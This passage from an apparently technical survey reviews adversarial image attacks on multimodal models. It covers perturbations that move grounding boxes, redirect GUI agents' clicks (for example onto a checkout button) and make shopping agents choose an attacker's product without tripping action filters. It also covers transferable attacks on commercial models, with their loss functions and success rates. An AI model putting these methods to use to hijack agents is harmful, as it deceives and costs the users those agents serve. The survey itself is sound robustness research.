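This requires the gradients of the whole model. The attacker can also make the attack targeted by maximising the probability of the tokens for another box.

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested both approaches on the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2. They used RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which pair photographs with phrases that each describe one object. They ran PGD for 100 steps with ε = 16/255 and scored boxes at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

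Without an attack, MiniGPT-v2 averaged 81.15% over the eight test splits. Attacking the embedding cut this to 23.24%. According to the paper's text, attacking the coordinates cut it to 33.90%, but the eight figures in the paper's table average 38.90%, so 33.90% is probably a misprint.

The attack with more access did less damage, which is odd. Gradients through the whole model also pass through the encoder, so a good search should find a perturbation at least as harmful as the one the encoder-only attack finds. Gao and colleagues suggest that the coordinate attack mainly disturbs text generation, which may matter less in a task that relies heavily on the image. Later work on screenshots suggests that the loss function is the cause instead.

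They also ran two targeted attacks. The first aimed to make the model answer every request with the same box in the top left corner, covering 4% of the image. It succeeded 61.84% of the time, compared with 0.13% on unaltered images. The second aimed to swap the boxes, so that a request for one object returned the box of the next. It succeeded 30.14% of the time, but MiniGPT-v2 returned the next object's box 8.89% of the time without any attack.

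Swapping is harder because the answer still has to depend on the request. A perturbation that sends everything to the corner only has to produce one fixed string of digits, whatever the request or picture. A perturbation that swaps boxes has to make the model give each object the wrong position while still telling the objects apart, and the required digits differ from picture to picture. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the difference to the corner box being both fixed and larger. Its size probably matters less, since many of the objects people describe in photographs cover more than 4% of the picture.

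### Buttons and fields on a screen

A graphical user interface (GUI) grounding model locates where an agent operating a computer should click. It takes a screenshot and an instruction and returns a point or a box, and the agent clicks on the point or the centre of the box. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tested three such models, SeeClick, OS-Atlas and UGround, on ScreenSpot-v2, which has 1,272 tasks on mobile, desktop and web screens. A click is correct if it lands inside the right element.

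The first condition was natural noise. The study tested OS-Atlas and UGround with random noise, blur, colour changes and contrast changes, but left out changes in lighting, perspective and rotation because screenshots don't come from a camera. None of the tested changes did much harm, and the largest drop was 5.27%, for OS-Atlas under blur. Limiting the screenshots to about 200,000 pixels, SeeClick's input size, reduced accuracy far more, from 82.33% to 44.85% for OS-Atlas and from 86.81% to 70.20% for UGround.

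The untargeted attack pushed the image embedding away from its original value, as in the work on photographs. The targeted attack used the whole model and aimed for a region in the top left corner, about a fiftieth of the screen's width and height. Both used 100 steps of PGD with ε = 16/255. The table gives the success rates, averaged over text elements and icons.

| Model and resolution | Unaltered accuracy | Untargeted: mobile | Desktop | Web | Targeted: mobile | Desktop | Web |
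|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, high | 82.3% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| UGround, high | 86.8% | 33.3% | 55.9% | 34.8% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 4.9% |
| SeeClick, low | 52.1% | 70.4% | 79.9% | 67.9% | 44.5% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| OS-Atlas, low | 44.9% | 50.2% | 64.6% | 75.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| UGround, low | 70.2% | 57.3% | 78.2% | 77.2% | 10.3% | 34.5% | 25.1% |

The untargeted figures are the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed. At high resolution, OS-Atlas lost 59.00% of its accuracy on average and UGround lost 41.32%, leaving them correct about 35% and 52% of the time, respectively. Accuracy fell more for icons than for text on every platform.

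Mobile screens were usually the hardest to attack, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to simpler layouts. Element size may also play a part, because a click can drift further on a larger button and still land on it. In a sample of ScreenSpot-v2 elements that another study used as attack targets, the median element covered 1.4% of a mobile screen, 0.73% of a desktop screen and 0.39% of a web page.

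The newer models, OS-Atlas and UGround, resisted the targeted attack better than SeeClick did, but a better attack later steered both much more often. The earlier attack sent SeeClick to the chosen corner 76.33% of the time, but at high resolution it sent OS-Atlas there only 0.43% of the time and UGround 9.85%. Zhao and colleagues suspected that OS-Atlas is harder to steer because it writes a whole box, which takes four numbers instead of two.

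### What a misplaced click does

A person may notice a mistake in a caption, but an agent acts on a wrong coordinate immediately, and its click may submit a form, follow a link or buy something. In one example from *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) altered a screenshot of a web page, and UGround clicked the checkout button instead of an item's quantity field.

Many untargeted misses will do less harm than this, since the click may land on an empty part of the screen. The agent then has to detect that nothing useful happened, which current agents often fail to do. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents cope with everyday disturbances such as pop-ups and lost network connections. The agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B sometimes wrongly attributed a change to its own previous action, and it kept clicking when there was no connection. Although these disturbances were not attacks, an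 agent that misreads the effects of its actions is unlikely to recover well from a click that an attacker has moved.

### The hundreds digit

Changing the last digit of a coordinate by one moves a click one unit on the 0-to-1000 scale, while the same change to the hundreds digit moves it 100 units, a tenth of the screen, which is enough to miss most buttons. The coordinate attacks of 2024 and 2025 treated every token of the answer alike, so an attack could improve its loss substantially by turning 412 into 413, which barely moves the click.

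Ran and Zhao's loss weights each digit of a coordinate by its place value. For each digit position, they compute the expected digit, Σ v · p(v), from the model's probabilities p(0) to p(9). They multiply the expected digits by 100, 10 and 1 and add the results to get an expected coordinate, which varies smoothly with the pixels. The untargeted attack maximises the distance between the expected click and the correct one.

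This doesn't work well for a targeted attack, because the model writes the most probable digit rather than the expected value. Suppose the attacker wants a 5, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.48 to 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The expected value is 5, but the model writes 1. The targeted attack therefore raises the probability of each desired digit directly, with a weight of 100 for the hundreds, 10 for the tens and 1 for the ones.

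They compared these losses with the older ones on OS-Atlas and UGround, using ScreenSpot-v2 and the same budget of 16/255. The success rates count only tasks that the model solved on the unaltered screenshot. The targets were other real elements on the same screen, chosen at random.

| What the attack optimises | Untargeted: OS-Atlas | UGround | Targeted: OS-Atlas | UGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
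| Image embedding | 58.45% | 42.21% | – | – |
| All tokens of the answer | 37.91% | 27.07% | 13.13% | 15.61% |
| Digits only, equal weights | 43.88% | 26.98% | 35.24% | 50.69% |
| Digits weighted by place | 62.65% | 53.87% | 44.86% | 62.67% |
| Expected click position | 75.07% | 72.93% | 15.73% | 27.59% |

The embedding attack did almost exactly as well as it had for Zhao and colleagues, replicating their result. It also beat the attack on all tokens, as it had on MiniGPT-v2. But the attack on the expected click position, which also goes through the whole model, did much better than either. The coordinate attack on MiniGPT-v2 therefore probably came second because of a poor loss function, and the model's 34% or 39% accuracy under attack probably overstates its robustness.

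The attacks were still effective with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. On a subset of 300 tasks for each attack, the untargeted attack succeeded about 54% of the time on both models, while the targeted attack succeeded 24.91% of the time on OS-Atlas and 34.67% on UGround.

The targeted rates are far above those of 2025, when the target was a tiny corner region rather than a real button. Target size probably does not explain the difference, because Ran and Zhao hit the smallest quarter of their targets on OS-Atlas about as often as the largest quarter (46.8% and 46.2%). Distance mattered more, with the rate falling to 32.0% for the quarter of targets furthest from the correct element. The corner may also have been difficult because it usually contains nothing to click on, and these models have learned to pick out elements.

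The attack often failed to transfer between OS-Atlas and UGround, even though both models derive from Qwen2-VL. Perturbations computed on OS-Atlas misled UGround 17.01% of the time, and those computed on UGround misled OS-Atlas 38.56% of the time. Saving the altered screenshots as JPEG files at quality 75 cut untargeted success to below 20% and targeted success to below 5%. But Ran and Zhao did not design the attack to survive compression, so an attack designed for it could well succeed more often.

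### Attacks on newer agents

An attacker who computes a perturbation for one fixed screenshot also needs the page to stay the same, but real pages change. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025), two existing attacks made OS-Atlas take the attacker's intended action only 5.26% and 6.81% of the time when the page content varied. Work from 2026 therefore assumes an attacker who controls a small part of the screen and can't predict the rest.

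Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, consider a seller who uploads a product photograph to an online shop. The seller doesn't know where on the page the photograph will appear, so the attack targets the model's attention scores rather than a fixed coordinate. These scores determine how much each part of the screenshot contributes as the model writes its answer. The attack alters the photograph by at most 8/255 to maximize the share of visual attention it receives, averaged over all positions and many competing products.

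The attention attack was tested on four models, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL and EvoCUA, using pages with five products. The agents chose the altered product 83.7% of the time, compared with about 20% for the unaltered photographs. A rival attack, which raised the probability of a response favouring the product, reached 61.1%. On a page with eight holiday lets, the attention attack reached 50.5%, compared with 11.2% without it. It worked almost as well on three of four fine-tuned versions of these models but hardly at all on proprietary models.

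The resulting purchase looks normal to the user, and Seip and Hein point out that a filter on the agent's actions has nothing suspicious to detect. They found that JPEG compression weakened the attack, but that including the compression in the optimisation restored much of the attack's strength.

Attackers can add visible decoys without access to any model's weights. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose harmless icons, and places to put them, that neither covered nor closely copied the correct element. Over up to five rounds of three attempts each, they kept the most disruptive version of the screenshot and added more icons to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the correct element at least once in 22.24% of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 31.70%, compared with 3.23% and 8.43% for randomly chosen icons. The repeated attempts raised these rates,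 and Claude's was only 7.03% after the first round. A person could see the extra icons but might not find them out of place.

Such decoys change what the screen shows, as do the altered page layouts in *GUI-Perturbed* (2026). Both test how easily a model confuses similar elements but not how it reacts to imperceptible pixel changes.

### Boxes compared with entities

A predicted box can be partly right. If an attack lowers its IoU from 0.9 to 0.55, the box is visibly worse but still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy at a single threshold can therefore hide damage, and it helps to report several thresholds, as *FORUM* (2026) does for objects in photographs. An entity link is either right or wrong, so a linker that picks the film instead of the book of the same name gets no partial credit. A click is also scored as right or wrong, but any point inside the button counts as right.

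Whether a model outputs coordinates or picks from a list of candidates also affects the attacker. Coordinates have an order, so an attack can push a click further and further away, and Ran and Zhao's loss exploits this. Candidate indices have no useful order, since if the correct candidate is 3, choosing 4 is as wrong as choosing 9. But the attacker usually has to change only one token to change an index, while making the model output a box of the attacker's choice may require changing a dozen digits.

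Guessing inflates accuracy more when a model picks from a short list of candidates than when it locates a small element on a screen. With three candidates, 35% accuracy would be close to chance. A random click would hit an element that covers 1% of the screen only 1% of the time, so the 35% accuracy that OS-Atlas retained under the embedding attack shows that it could still locate some elements.

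Locating objects may also be more fragile than naming them. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, replaced the image vectors covering an object with an average vector in the language model's input. InternVL-3.5's score for locating the object fell from 72.64% to 11.27%, while its score for naming it fell from 83.30% to 33.19%. When they shuffled all the image vectors instead, the locating score fell to 4.70% but the naming score only to 81.19%. A perturbation that disrupted only the model's information about position could therefore make it much worse at locating objects while barely affecting how well it names them.

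The reverse, where an attack changes the object's name but leaves the box in place, is less likely. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that locating an object depends partly on the components that identify it, so an attack that makes a model mistake the apple for a tomato may well move the box too. But their naming task used everyday categories, and telling two similar people or buildings apart probably needs finer detail that a perturbation could destroy more easily.

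## Transferred attacks on commercial models

The attacks on screens often failed to transfer to other models. Attacks that change how a model interprets an ordinary photograph transfer much better. In tests from 2026, most attempts made commercial models describe something like a picture the attacker had chosen. The effect on entity linking depends on how closely the description has to match that picture.

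### Why a perturbation carries over

The attacker starts with two pictures. The source x_s is the one the attacker alters, and the target x_t shows what the model should report instead. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, look for a change that brings the source close to the target in several open vision encoders f₁ to f_M at once:

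minimise Σ D(f_m(x_s + δ), f_m(x_t)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

D is a distance between two embeddings, for example one minus their cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the encoders. The formula includes neither the commercial model nor the wording of its answer. The attack works if the commercial model's encoder also places the altered source near the target. The language model then receives much the same vectors as for the target picture, so it describes that picture.

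Using several encoders matters because each has its own quirks. Suppose a faint texture makes one encoder mistake a boat for a cat. An attacker who uses only that encoder can't tell the quirk from a feature that other encoders share, and the search will exploit whichever lowers the distance faster. If the attack instead sums the distances from five encoders, exploiting the quirk lowers only one term, while a change that all five encode as fur or ears lowers every term. The hidden encoder probably learned from similar photographs, so it is more likely to respond to the shared features than to the quirk.

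Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, measured how much the extra encoders help. Using three CLIP encoders instead of one raised their attack's success rate on 100 pairs from 6% to 43% for GPT-5.4, from 23% to 82% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 14% to 55% for Gemini 3 Flash. The benefit of using several encoders may also help explain the poor transfer between the GUI models OS-Atlas and UGround, since Ran and Zhao computed each perturbation on a single model.

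Attacks also transfer better when they use different kinds of encoders. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added two encoders to the three CLIP models used by an older method, M-Attack. One came from the small MLLM InternVL3-1B, and the other was DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. Attack success rose by 7.5 to 23 points on six open MLLMs. The largest gain was on InternVL3-78B, which is in the same family as one of the added encoders, so part of that gain is transfer between related models.

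A single vector for the whole picture also loses detail, so Jia and colleagues compare groups of patches as well. Without this step, their average success rate on a sample of 100 pairs fell from 85.5% to 69.2%. They prove that matching patches helps under certain assumptions about how the encoders' gradients relate to the hidden model's. But they note that the proof does not show that any particular commercial model meets those assumptions, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

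### Results on commercial models

Jia and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and paired each with a random target image from COCO. They computed the perturbations on five open encoders with ε = 16/255, sent the altered photographs to the commercial models and asked for a description of at most 25 words. Each commercial model also described the target images, and an attempt succeeded if another model judged the two descriptions similar enough.

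The IAU-FOA attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on average across six commercial models, ranging from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, the same test on five newer models gave an average of 66.7%. The rates were 55.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna, 59.6% for GPT-5.6-Terra, 61.4% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The table compares these averages with those of seven earlier attacks.

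| Attack | Six commercial models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.1% | – |
| AnyAttack | 0.6% | – |
| AdvDiffVLM | 15.9% | – |
| M-Attack | 34.8% | – |
| FOA-Attack | 39.7% | – |
| M-Attack-v2 | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Part of this progress may come from better encoders rather than better methods. Jia and colleagues write that they ran every earlier attack except AdvDiffVLM on the same five encoders as their own. But several of their figures for the older attacks look like results from the smaller sets of encoders those attacks originally used. For example, M-Attack succeeded 44.0% of the time on InternVL3-78B in their test, while Wang, Ma and colleagues measured 43.1% with three CLIP encoders and 66.1% with all five. MPCAttack uses the same five encoders by default, so the comparison with it avoids this problem, and the gain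 is still 16 points.

The figures for the older attacks agree well between papers. Jia and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeded 21.9% of the time on GPT-5.4; Wang, Ma and colleagues report 23.0%; and Yuan and colleagues report 23.4%. Jia is an author of two of these papers, but a separate group wrote the third.

It is hard to say whether newer models resist these attacks better. Across Jia and colleagues' two rounds, the success rate was 67–70% on the older GPT models and 56–61% on the newer ones. It fell by about seven points from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 but rose by nearly four points from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash. The drop on GPT models is clearer with the older MPCAttack, which succeeded 45.3% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 25.0–31.5% of the time on the three GPT-5.6 models. Similarly, Wang, Ma and colleagues' attack reached 92.5% on GPT-4o but only 60.8% on GPT-5.4. OpenAI's models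 seem to have become harder to attack this way, though better attacks have offset much of that gain. OpenAI does not disclose its encoders, so outsiders can't tell whether it added a defence or switched to an encoder that has less in common with the open ones.

These attacks need a fairly large budget. Yuan and colleagues varied the budget ε on 100 pairs and averaged the results over three commercial models. The success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. At 8/255, the entity-linking benchmark's normal budget, the attack succeeded less than half as often as at 16/255. Changes made with a budget of 16/255 are also easier to see. Wang, Ma and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.2 decibels for their altered pictures, which corresponds to a typical change of about 10 steps out of 255 in each pixel value. A careful viewer could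 notice that in a clear sky or on a plain wall.

Success also depends on the images. In their side experiments, Jia and colleagues used only 100 image pairs per model, and all three attacks they tried did about ten points better than on the 1,000 pairs. The 100 pairs were evidently easier, so one should be cautious when comparing success rates from small and large samples. The initial resemblance between source and target mattered little. Their average CLIP similarity was 0.475 for successful attacks on commercial models and 0.466 for failed ones.

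Wang, Ma and colleagues' attack worked poorly when the target was full of small text and the source had strong black-and-white patterns. Yuan and colleagues note that they did not design theirs for line drawings or screenshots with a lot of text. So success on photographs does not imply success on documents or the screens that computer-use agents work with. Common image filters do not fully protect photographs, since they lowered the success of IAU-FOA without stopping it.

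### The success threshold

The commercial model writes one caption for the altered source image and one for the target image. GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, without seeing either image. Jia and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5 as a success. They instruct GPT-4o to concentrate on the main subject and ignore fine details, and to reserve scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for "Same subject but different perspectives or missing details". An attack may well count as a success even if the target shows a black cat asleep on a laptop and the commercial model describes the altered image as a tabby cat in a garden.

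Two groups, Yuan et al. and Wang, Ma et al., used nearly the same prompt but also reported how results change with the threshold. The table gives the success of each group's own attack.

| Study | Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
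| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o | – | 92.5% | 73.7% | 20.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 | – | 60.8% | 31.8% | 3.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | – | 81.3% | 49.0% | 7.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 | – | 70.2% | 41.3% | 7.9% |
| | Claude 4.6 | – | 69.2% | 41.9% | 9.0% |
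| | Claude 4.7 | – | 76.5% | 49.6% | 9.5% |

The same images sent to GPT-5.4 give a success rate of 75% or 4%, depending on the similarity threshold. Jia and colleagues report success rates only at a threshold of 0.5, but their average similarity over the first six models was 0.60. Where the other two groups found an average close to 0.60, between 7% and 15% of attempts passed a threshold of 0.9, so IAU-FOA's success rate at that threshold would probably be in the same range.

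A threshold of 0.9 may still be too strict. People seldom describe the same photograph in nearly identical sentences, and a model that captions one picture twice may not either. A control could test this by captioning the unaltered target twice and having GPT-4o compare the captions. If only half of those pairs scored above 0.9, an attack could not be expected to succeed more than half the time at that threshold. None of the three groups reports such a control, but the rates at 0.9 probably understate how often the model described the altered picture as if it were the target.

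A threshold of 0.3 is too lax for at least one model, because an attack with hardly any effect would count as a success more than half the time. Yuan and colleagues also tested four weak attacks, which succeeded at most 2% of the time on nearly every model at the threshold of 0.5. On the open model Gemma-3-27B, they succeeded 9% to 16% of the time at 0.5 and 54% to 68% of the time at 0.3. Perhaps Gemma's captions resemble one another whatever the picture shows.

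Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out up to three main nouns from the target's caption, then checked whether those nouns, or synonyms, appeared in the caption of the altered picture. Counting keywords this way avoids having GPT-4o rate the similarity. At least one noun or its synonym appeared in 73% of cases for GPT-5.4, 83% for Gemini 3 Flash and 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. All of them appeared in only 20%, 21% and 28% of cases, respectively.

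Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, use a success threshold of 0.3. Their attack first asks an MLLM about partly covered versions of the source to find which regions most affect its answers. When they questioned the victim model itself, the attack succeeded on 97% of 100 pairs for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At a threshold of 0.5, these rates fall to 69%, 59% and 31%.

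To check GPT-4o's verdicts, three annotators judged whether each of 300 descriptions matched the target's content, without knowing what GPT-4o had decided. The annotators accepted 77.7% of the descriptions and GPT-4o accepted 79.3%, and they agreed on 93.7% of individual cases. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the standard much as people do, but the standard itself is still loose.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's comparison with older attacks is less convincing. In their test, M-Attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 9% of the time at the 0.3 threshold. Yuan and colleagues got 77.0% with the same attack, model, threshold and budget, and Jia and colleagues got 42.5% even at 0.5. A small sample can't explain so large a gap, so one of the set-ups was probably faulty. Since both other groups found much higher success rates for M-Attack, the large lead that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report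 on Claude is doubtful.

### From a cat to a named person

The COCO targets show things such as fire hydrants, kites and skiers. An attack that turns "a dog" into "a cat" has to move the picture into a large region of the embedding space, because any cat will do. Suppose an attacker instead wants a portrait of the actor James Doohan to be linked to his *Star Trek* colleague William Shatner. The model already recognises a man in a uniform, so the perturbation has to change the features that separate one face from another and produce Shatner's in particular. A change that only makes the face look different could link the portrait to anyone in the knowledge base.

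The caption test could not measure such an attack. A short description of either portrait might read "a man in a uniform looks at the camera". GPT-4o would rate two such captions as nearly identical, so the attack would count as a success even if the attacker had not changed the image. If a perturbation did make the model mistake one actor for the other, the captions might not show it. A proper test would ask the model for a name or a knowledge-base entry and check whether the answer matched the attacker's target, but none of these groups ran one.

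The results are still strong evidence that an attacker can stop a commercial model from linking an image to the right entity. If the model describes Doohan's portrait as a fire hydrant, it is unlikely to link the portrait to Doohan when it has only the image. Given a short list of candidates, it might still choose correctly by guessing or by using whatever traces of the face remain.

How hard it is to make a model choose a particular wrong entry depends largely on the other candidates. If the name is "Apple" and the candidates are the fruit and the company, the attacker only has to make the fruit look like a phone, which is the kind of change these attacks achieve. If the candidates are two politicians or two court buildings, the same success rates are a poor guide to whether an attack would work. Even then, the attacker has one advantage over the caption test, because the picture only has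 to end up closer to the chosen entry than to the others on the list.

### One perturbation for many pictures

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. On the graphics processors that Wang, Ma and colleagues used, this took between 85 and 245 seconds per picture for the five strongest methods in their comparison. A universal perturbation spares the attacker that work. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, look for a single δ that pulls any picture towards a given target:

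minimise E[L(x + δ, x_t; f)] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The average E is over both the pictures x and the hidden models f, and L measures how far the model's response to the altered picture is from its response to the target. The attacker can't compute this average for hidden models, so the search again uses open encoders and a small set of source pictures. The perturbation is then tested on pictures outside that set.

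Making one perturbation that works on many pictures is harder than attacking a single picture, because the perturbation can't build on what a particular picture contains. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, FOA-Attack used shadows in the source picture to suggest a cat. The perturbation worked on that picture but failed on another. Lu and colleagues designed their own method to avoid this dependence, and on unseen pictures it beat the best earlier universal attack by 23.7 points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. Both are older models, and GPT-4o was by far the easiest commercial model to attack in Wang, Ma and colleagues' tests, so the method may do worse on current ones.

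An attacker still needs a separate perturbation for each target, but this may not be much of a drawback for entity linking. Someone who wants many different photographs to be linked to the same product or company needs only one perturbation, and could add it to pictures created after it was found.

### Reasoning modes

Some commercial models can reason at length before they answer, which might help them detect a manipulated image. Yuan and colleagues ran the same attack with reasoning off and then on. Turning it on changed the attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. For the three older attacks they tried, the change was never more than four percentage points. They argue that the attack does its damage in the vision encoder, so the model's reasoning starts from vectors that are already wrong.

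Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found a similarly small change on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The version of their attack that never queries the victim succeeded 64% of the time without extended thinking and 60% with it, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 100 pairs. The successes with extended thinking were weak, however. Similarity averaged only 0.27 over all 100 pairs, so the 60 that passed the threshold of 0.3 averaged at most 0.45, which is below the level that Jia and colleagues require.

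Both tests asked only for a description of the image. A picture that the encoder represents as a cat contains no obvious contradiction, so the task gives a model little to reason about. In entity linking that uses both image and text, the text might describe an actor while the picture seems to show a fire hydrant. A reasoning model could use that mismatch as evidence that the picture is unreliable, but these experiments did not test whether it would.

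## Ordinary noise, wrong images and changed layouts

Models also make mistakes on images that nobody has tampered with. A photograph may be blurred or heavily compressed, a knowledge base may hold the wrong picture for an entry, and a web page's design may change. Tests of these problems measure a model's average performance, whereas attacks measure its performance under the worst change an attacker can find.

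### Average and worst cases

A model that handles ordinary faults well may still fail badly under attack. The screenshot model OS-Atlas lost at most 5.27% under noise, blur and colour changes, but 59% under an adversarial perturbation. A model trained to resist attacks can also fail on ordinary corruptions, because many of them change pixels by more than the attacker's budget allows. Blurring the edge between a black area and a white one can change nearby pixel values by about 127 steps out of 255, and training against perturbations of 4 or 8 steps doesn't prepare a model for that. In an example from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, LLaVA described a table with a vase of flowers under the mildest glass blur. Under the strongest, with a vision encoder trained to resist attacks, it described a window with a reflection of a person.

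### Degraded photographs

Sensor noise comes from heat or poor light, according to *Know What You do not Know* (2025). Most digital photographs have gone through JPEG compression. Noise adds fine detail that isn't in the scene, blur removes fine detail, and fog or snow hides parts of the scene.

Image corruption may matter little for simple questions about a picture. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) tested a model on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, under five corruptions at three severities each. Accuracy stayed between 55.3% and 61.3% and didn't fall steadily with severity. Under overexposure, it rose from 56.8% at the mildest level to 60.5% at the most severe, so differences of a few points are probably due to chance.

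Locating a person is more sensitive to some kinds of damage. In *HorusEye*, Yara (2026) added simulated fog and smoke to 3,811 RefCOCO photographs of people and made a "thermal" version of each. The table gives the mean IoU between predicted and true boxes for two models, both small or old by current standards.

| Model | Unaltered | Fog | Smoke | "Thermal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.638 | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
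| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.214 |

The thermal pictures are greyscale copies, with each pixel set to 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. They contain no information about heat, so the result can't be applied to thermal cameras. It may not show that the models see badly without colour either, because RefCOCO phrases often identify someone by the colour of their clothes, and nobody can find "the man in the red coat" in a greyscale crowd except by guessing. Separately scoring the phrases that have no colour words would show how much of the loss comes from phrases that depend on colour.

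Yara also gave the models hints such as "look more to the left" when their first box was wrong. After two hints on greyscale pictures, Gemini's mean IoU rose from 0.202 to 0.298, while Qwen2-VL's fell from 0.115 to 0.109. Gemini's score was still well below the usual threshold of 0.5. The hints also depended on knowing the correct box, and a real user may not know it.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of entity recognition in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*. They showed four open models pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. A model had to answer yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same type, which random answers would achieve only one time in 16. They then increased the blur, noise, compression and downsampling in steps, and repeated the questions after each step. Some entities remained recognisable at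 the maximum level, while others became unrecognisable at lower levels.

Vo and colleagues discarded some of these failures to balance their data, so their final counts don't give a failure rate. They also removed every question that any of the four models could answer from a blank white picture. Ordinary question sets include such questions, and accuracy on them would stay high however badly the picture was damaged. This may be part of the reason the GQA results vary so little.

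### Wrinkles found by search

An attack can use distortions that look natural. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) warped photographs to look as if they were printed on creased cloth. Their program adds wavy patterns at three scales to get a surface height at each point in the picture. It then shifts the content at each point in proportion to the surface's slope there and adjusts the brightness according to the height.

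Hu and colleagues searched for artificial creases that would cause errors. They used a genetic algorithm to try up to 350 combinations of settings per picture, first to find one that made the model misclassify the picture and then to find one that also looked natural. The algorithm used the model's class probabilities but no gradients. On 300 COCO photographs, the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP fell from 93% to 42%. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same encoder, and its share of correct answers on the same altered pictures fell from 68% to 45%.

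It is unclear how much of this is due to the search. A variant labelled "random" lowered CLIP's accuracy to 53%, but Hu and colleagues don't define it. If it means wrinkles with randomly drawn settings, 40 of the 51 points were lost without any search, and the experiment mostly measures ordinary robustness to strong creases. The creases seem to be strong, since GPT-4o's rating of how natural the pictures looked fell from 3.65 to 2.51. They were all simulated, and photographs of real creased posters or clothes could give different results. The tests also didn't include locating objects, where the warping would move the correct box too.

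### Pictures of the wrong thing

A sharp picture can still belong to the wrong entity. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Trust Images*, tested how such mismatches affect entity alignment, using the knowledge graphs FB15K and DB15K. They picked 20%, 50% or 80% of the entities at random and shuffled their pictures so that none kept its own. Every method they compared got worse as the share rose. Their own method, RA-MMEA, was the most accurate at every level, and its accuracy fell much less than that of two earlier methods, MEAformer and RICEA. They show these results only as curves.

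RA-MMEA describes each entity by four vectors, for its picture, its position in the graph, its relations and its attributes. It first computes how relevant each kind of data m is to each kind j:

s(m, j) = exp(φ(h_m) · φ(h_j) / d) / Σₙ exp(φ(h_m) · φ(h_n) / d)

Here h_m is the vector for kind m, φ is a learned projection and d is a constant. The model adds up these relevances for each kind and converts the four sums into weights that total 1. A picture that agrees with the rest of the entity's data should get a high weight. The model then samples a yes or no for whether the picture is reliable, using its weight as the probability of a yes.

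If the draw is no, RA-MMEA discards the picture's vector and generates a substitute from the other three. An encoder compresses them into a mean and a spread, the model samples a point from that distribution, and a decoder turns the point into a vector that a suitable picture might have produced. Discarding the doubtful picture matched 84.9% of entities correctly, compared with 83.5% when the model kept it at a reduced weight alongside the substitute.

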